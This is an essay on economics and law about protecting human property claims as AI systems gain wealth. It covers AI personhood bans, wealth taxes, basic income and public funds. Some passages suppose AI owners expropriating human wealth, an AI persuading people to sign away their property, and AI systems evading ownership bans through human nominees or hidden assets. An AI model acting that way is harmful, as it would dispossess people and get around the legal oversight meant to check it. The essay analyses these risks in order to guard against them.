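Nobody has broken the law or treated the family differently from an AI landowner, so this example meets Hanson's condition. It also avoids much of the damage that Assadi expects to deter expropriation. Economists have long favored land taxes because the amount of land stays the same however heavily a government taxes it. If the government divided the revenue among its citizens, the family might gain more than it lost. If the government spent the money on more computing power, the family would lose nine-tenths of the land's value and receive nothing.

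Defenders of human property reply that people could hold shares that grow with the economy, and that any group that voted to tax another's assets would risk having its own taxed in return. This defense is strongest when people and AI systems own the same things. If people mostly owned land while AI systems mostly owned chips and software, the AI systems could support a high land tax at little cost to themselves. Owning land would protect a family against rising rents but not against this tax.

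Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite case, in which human governments tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' property rights become worthless. They find it reassuring that governments rarely treat foreign companies or noncitizen residents this way, because extreme taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. The same protection would extend to human property only while AI systems gained something from dealing with people.

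*On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an AI system much smarter than people could acquire their property without changing the law, by persuading them to sign it away in contracts that any court would uphold.

### When would human property be most at risk?

Salib and Goldstein's argument works best early on, while AI systems still need human work and people can still inflict serious losses in a war. Assadi's argument works best much later, when many AI systems of differing ability have savings, expect to become obsolete, and would gain little from seizing the small share that people own. Hanson's argument could apply in either period if AI systems depend on the same law as people and cannot easily rewrite it to people's disadvantage.

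The transition looks most dangerous, because human work might already have lost its value while people still owned most of the world's wealth. If people owned 90% of that wealth, AI owners as a group would gain from seizing it unless doing so destroyed more than 90% of all wealth. A few AI systems with modest savings would have little to lose compared with what they could take. If people's only protection were AI owners' fear of damaging the property system, it would work only once AI systems owned a large share of the economy.

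Slow change would help by giving AI systems time to build up savings and come to depend on the law while people could still defend themselves. If AI made human work worthless within a few years, AI owners might have only a small stake in the law when people lost their bargaining power.

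## Which rules could protect human claims, and what would they cost?

Governments could intervene at any of four points: before an AI system has any savings, when it chooses what to buy, while its wealth compounds, or once income reaches people. Rules that apply earlier need less administration, but they also leave AI systems with less to lose by breaking the law.

### Forbidding AI ownership

An AI system that cannot own anything has no lawful way to start saving. Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, which is the ability to hold rights and duties, including property rights: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026).

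The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law in a Utah court as vague and unconstitutional. Tennessee's law, according to FastDemocracy's summary, clarifies that "person" in the state code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any kind of machine.

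These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. Alexander and Caviola think their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood. The laws also don't address whether AI systems may run a corporation, which is a large gap because a corporation is a legal person and can own property. Tennessee itself recognizes companies governed by algorithm.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would close much of that gap. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, which would rule out A-corps (companies that people own and AI systems run).

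Ohio's bill had not become law by September 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. A Missouri bill that would also bar AI from holding title to property had a committee hearing in March 2026, according to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 the same month.

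The Ohio bill could be expensive because of the word "control". Its definition of AI covers software that follows fixed rules, so a pension fund's trading program might count as an AI system controlling a financial account. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Married to the Wrong Idea* that the bill would hamper smart contracts, which are programs that move digital assets automatically when agreed conditions are met. The bill also doesn't rank the parties who might be responsible for an AI system. If a start-up licensed a model that then earned $1 million, both the start-up and the model's developer might claim the money.

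In Argentina, by contrast, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May 2026 that would create a new type of company for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. Someone who might have to pay the company's debts has a strong reason to monitor it. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. If it passes, bans elsewhere might simply push AI-run companies to move to Argentina.

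An imperfect ban can still protect the human share. Suppose it cut leakage, the part of the return on human-owned capital that ends up as AI-owned assets, from 10% to 1%. By the earlier formula, people would then keep 93% instead of 50% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold.

An AI system could most easily get around a ban by using a human nominee, and Growiec and colleagues mention human "puppets" as one way such a system might operate. If AI wealth would otherwise grow 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, a nominee who charged 5% a year to stay loyal would cancel that advantage. A nominee devoted to the system or afraid of it would charge much less. Governments could make nominees easier to find by requiring every company to disclose who really controls it, though human owners would have more paperwork and less privacy.

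The main argument against banning AI ownership is that AI systems without property have no stake in the laws that protect everyone else's property. Alexander and Caviola add that a judge could punish a lawbreaking AI by cutting off its access to computing power. But a court could do that even if the AI owned nothing, so only fines and similar penalties require AI systems to have property. Alexander and Caviola also say nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would influence AI behavior, and they suggest testing narrow forms of legal status on a small scale. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post about the state bills, raises the opposite concern, that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources.

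A legislature can repeal a ban on AI ownership, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it objects that these laws close the question permanently. It would probably also be easier to grant property rights later than to take property back from rich AI owners. A more serious problem is that the AI systems that still built up savings under a ban would be those willing to break the law, and the tax authorities would not know what they had.

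### Letting AI systems own less

Alexander and Caviola prefer narrower bans, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. These limits could leave an AI system with something to lose while making it harder for its wealth to compound.

A spending-only account would let an AI system spend its pay but not buy shares, bonds or anything else that yields income. Its claim on output would then depend on its pay and could not compound. But it is hard to decide what counts as spending. In Korinek's model, a machine uses resources to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply. An AI system that rents chips to run another copy of itself may be consuming or investing, depending on whether the copy earns money.

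Expiry dates on an AI system's savings would limit compounding without banning it. A system that saves $1 million a year and earns 10% on its savings has about $1.2 billion after 50 years. If each year's savings and their earnings expired after ten years, the system would never have more than about $16 million. But it could lend its oldest money to another system just before the deadline, or swap it for newer money, so regulators would have to track the age of every dollar through every trade. The system might also spend heavily as the deadline approached, perhaps on lobbying.

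A cap on each system's wealth would be easy to evade by copying. With a cap of $1 million, a million copies could together hold $1 trillion. A cap on all AI-owned wealth would avoid this, but it could make human property less secure. If AI systems could never own more than 10% of the world's wealth, they would always have much less to lose from breaking the property system than they could gain by seizing the 90% or more that people own.

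Lawmakers could also reserve particular assets for people. Korinek's September 2018 slides include a "human reservation" of some property rights among three long-run policies for protecting people. If only people could own land, AI systems would have to rent it from them, and the rent would grow with the economy as long as land kept its share of income. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so reserving them would guarantee people only that much unless AI systems made those resources scarcer. Most of the money would go to people who already owned land.

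Thailand generally bars foreigners from owning land, but some get around the rule with Thai nominees or long leases. AI systems could get around a similar ban by using human nominees or long leases. A lease of several centuries would be practically equivalent to ownership, but a short lease would discourage an AI system from building an expensive data center on the land.

Korinek's second policy is to guarantee everyone a subsistence income, which technology might make cheaper to provide. This protects the amount people receive but not their share of output. If the goods everyone needs cost 10% of output today and their prices don't change, they will cost 1% after output has grown tenfold. If AI buyers bid up the price of food and housing as fast as output grows, the guarantee will still cost 10%. Because prices could rise, the guarantee would have to promise a set of goods, or enough money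 to buy them, instead of a fixed sum. The third policy is to steer technological progress, which could mean favoring machines that use less of the land and energy people need.

Barring AI systems from owning voting shares would require little change, because companies already issue shares with unequal votes. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) gives Meta as an extreme case, with Mark Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. But nonvoting shares usually pay the same dividends as voting ones, so this rule would protect people's control of companies without reducing dilution. It also wouldn't restrain an AI that managed a company without owning any of it.

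### How high would a tax on AI wealth have to be?

Instead of forbidding AI systems to invest, governments could tax their wealth each year and pay the money to people. Suppose AI wealth grows 10% a year and human wealth 5%. If AI systems own a share s of all wealth and people save everything they receive, the tax that holds both shares steady is

t = (10% − 5%) × (1 − s)

When AI systems own 10% of wealth, the tax is 4.5% of their wealth a year. For example, if AI systems own $10 trillion and people own $90 trillion, a year of growth might bring AI systems to $11 trillion and people to $94.5 trillion. The tax then moves $0.45 trillion from AI systems to people, leaving AI systems with $10.55 trillion and people with $94.95 trillion, which is still 10% and 90%.

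When AI systems own half of all wealth, a 2.5% tax is enough to close the 5-point gap, because it slows the growth of AI wealth by 2.5 points and the transfers speed up the growth of human wealth by the same amount. When AI systems own only 10%, human wealth is nine times as large as AI wealth, so the transfers add just half a point to its growth. The other 4.5 points must come from slowing the growth of AI wealth.

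If people spend the transfers, their wealth grows no faster than before, and the tax must remove the whole gap by itself.

| AI share of wealth | Tax if people save all transfers | Tax if they save half | Tax if they spend all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5% |

How much people own depends heavily on whether they save the transfers. If AI systems hold half of all wealth and people save them, human wealth grows 7.5% a year and is 37 times larger after 50 years. If people spend the transfers, it grows 5% a year and is 11 times larger. But people who have lost their wages would need to spend much of what they received, so a policy that relied on everybody saving it would probably fail.

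The tax also has to last as long as the gap does. Unions in California have campaigned for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. A single tax of that size on AI wealth would undo only about one year of a 5-point gap.

Evasion would matter more over time. If AI systems owned 10% of all wealth and hid a tenth of their share from the tax, the hidden part would keep growing at 10% a year while everything else grew at about 5.5%, and would equal all other wealth after about a century. Registered AI ownership would be easier to tax than ownership through nominees, which is a reason to prefer a tax to a ban that many AI systems could evade.

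A tax could also preserve people's share of wealth while reducing the amount they own. Suppose AI owners respond by investing elsewhere, and human wealth grows only 4% a year before transfers. The tax needed to hold the AI share at 10% rises to 5.4%, and human wealth grows 4.6% a year after transfers. After 30 years, people own 90% of all wealth instead of the 69% they would have owned without the tax, but their total wealth is about 11% lower.

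### What should governments tax?

Owners can move capital out of a country that taxes it. Suppose capital earns 10% a year everywhere, and moving it abroad costs the owner the equivalent of 1% a year. If a government takes 3 percentage points of the return, owners keep 7% at home but could keep 9% abroad. A country acting alone can therefore take only about 1 point, well below the 2.5 to 5 points needed to hold human and AI shares steady in most of the cases above.

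Owners can't move a data center to avoid a capital tax, but they can stop replacing its chips, which lose most of their value within five years. Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital taxes would in many cases need international cooperation. They also describe a proposal by Garman to base companies' contributions on their domestic sales, since a company that wants a country's customers has to sell there.

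Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but natural resources account for so little of today's income that even a very high tax on them would raise less than 5% of that income. Assessors would also have to separate the value of the land from that of the buildings on it. Energy use is easier to measure because meters already exist, and taxing it would encourage AI companies to use less.

Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware to end up earning nearly all income. If so, a tax on hardware would have a much larger base, and a tax on the use of AI models might reduce inequality for a while but later raise almost nothing. If instead a few developers can keep charging high prices for their models, the tax on AI use would remain useful for longer.

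Larsen and colleagues propose that countries cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and distribute the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would have to pay before building the machines, which would make evasion harder. But the cap would deliberately restrict growth, and the plan would need close monitoring and agreement between countries.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes during the transition and tax capital directly later. Growiec and colleagues explain that a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose a household can spend $100 now or invest it until it doubles. With a 25% tax on purchases, the household can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what it gets. If the government instead took half of the investment gain, the household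 would end up with $150, gaining $50 from waiting instead of $100.

Consumption taxes usually take a larger fraction of poor people's income than of rich people's, although governments can design them to be progressive. They would also miss most of the growth in AI wealth if AI owners reinvested all their income, because buying a new data center is not consumption.

### Payments or shares?

Growiec and colleagues note that experiments with universal basic income have generally found only small effects on how much people work, though no country has adopted the policy permanently. Paying everyone the same amount does not by itself narrow the dollar gap between rich and poor. If households with incomes of $20,000 and $200,000 each receive $10,000, the richer one still has $180,000 more, though its income is now seven times the other's instead of ten. How much the policy reduces inequality therefore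 depends mainly on who pays for it.

A fixed payment also falls behind in a growing economy. In a country that produces $80,000 per person, a payment of $12,000 is 15% of output per person. If output per person grows 10% a year, the same payment is about 2% of it after 20 years. Adjusting the payment for inflation would let people keep buying the same goods, but their spending power would still fall further behind that of AI owners and rich people who wanted the same land. Setting the payment at 15% of output per person would solve this. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against linking payments to output.

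Universal basic capital gives people a stake in income-earning assets instead. In Garman's version, large companies would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. For example, a company with 90 million shares could issue 10 million new ones to the fund, giving it a tenth of the company. Existing shareholders, including people with pensions, would bear the cost. If they feared that the government would soon demand more, they might invest less.

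Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies as insurance. People's stakes would be worth a lot if AI succeeded, and if it failed, the government would not be committed to paying them a fixed income. Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital and a basic income paid for by capital taxes can produce the same distribution of income. They speculate that giving people shares would work better in practice, because owners who keep their capital and are taxed on it have a reason to hide it or move it abroad.

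They argue that the policy will last only if people cannot sell their stakes or accumulate other people's. Otherwise, poor households would sell first, and AI systems might be among the buyers. This rule would keep part of the economy under human ownership even if the law let AI systems own assets. But someone who urgently needed money for surgery could not raise it by selling their stake.

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality among people, which is different from the human share of wealth. Moving stock from rich people to poor people reduces inequality without making humanity any richer. To raise the human share, the assets or tax revenue would have to come from AIs that own wealth.

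A public fund's own payments can also dilute the share of capital it holds for people. Suppose the fund holds 30% of all capital, every owner earns a 10% annual return, and all other owners reinvest everything. If the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, it grows 6% a year while the rest grows 10%. After 20 years it holds only 17% of all capital, even though its annual payments have more than tripled. To stay at 30%, it would need new shares or tax revenue every year.

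### Proposals for public funds in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor, Axios reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favors "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of cash. A fixed amount of computing power would probably lose value faster than a fixed payment, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. A fixed percentage of the world's computing power would hold its value much better.

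*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public fund that would receive 1% to 5% of the equity of companies that received major public research grants, public computing power or government contracts. The fund would also receive money from a levy on the value added by automation. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a digital record naming its legal owner, who would pay the levy, so machines would not need to become legal persons.

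The levy would be hard to calculate. Accountants would have to estimate how much of a task's value came from people, software, robots, data and other capital, and the tax rate would depend on factors such as worker training and market concentration. Companies would have an incentive to dispute each estimate. A company might also report few displaced workers because it had never employed many. And if an AI system controlled a business through a nominee, the record would list only the nominee.

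Furendal describes other routes to collective ownership, including pension funds that buy shares in AI companies, citizens' funds that receive shares in place of some corporate profits, and outright nationalization. Furendal warns that in an undemocratic state, a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership. Even in a democracy, citizens who lived on payments from a public fund would depend on the government that controlled it. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.
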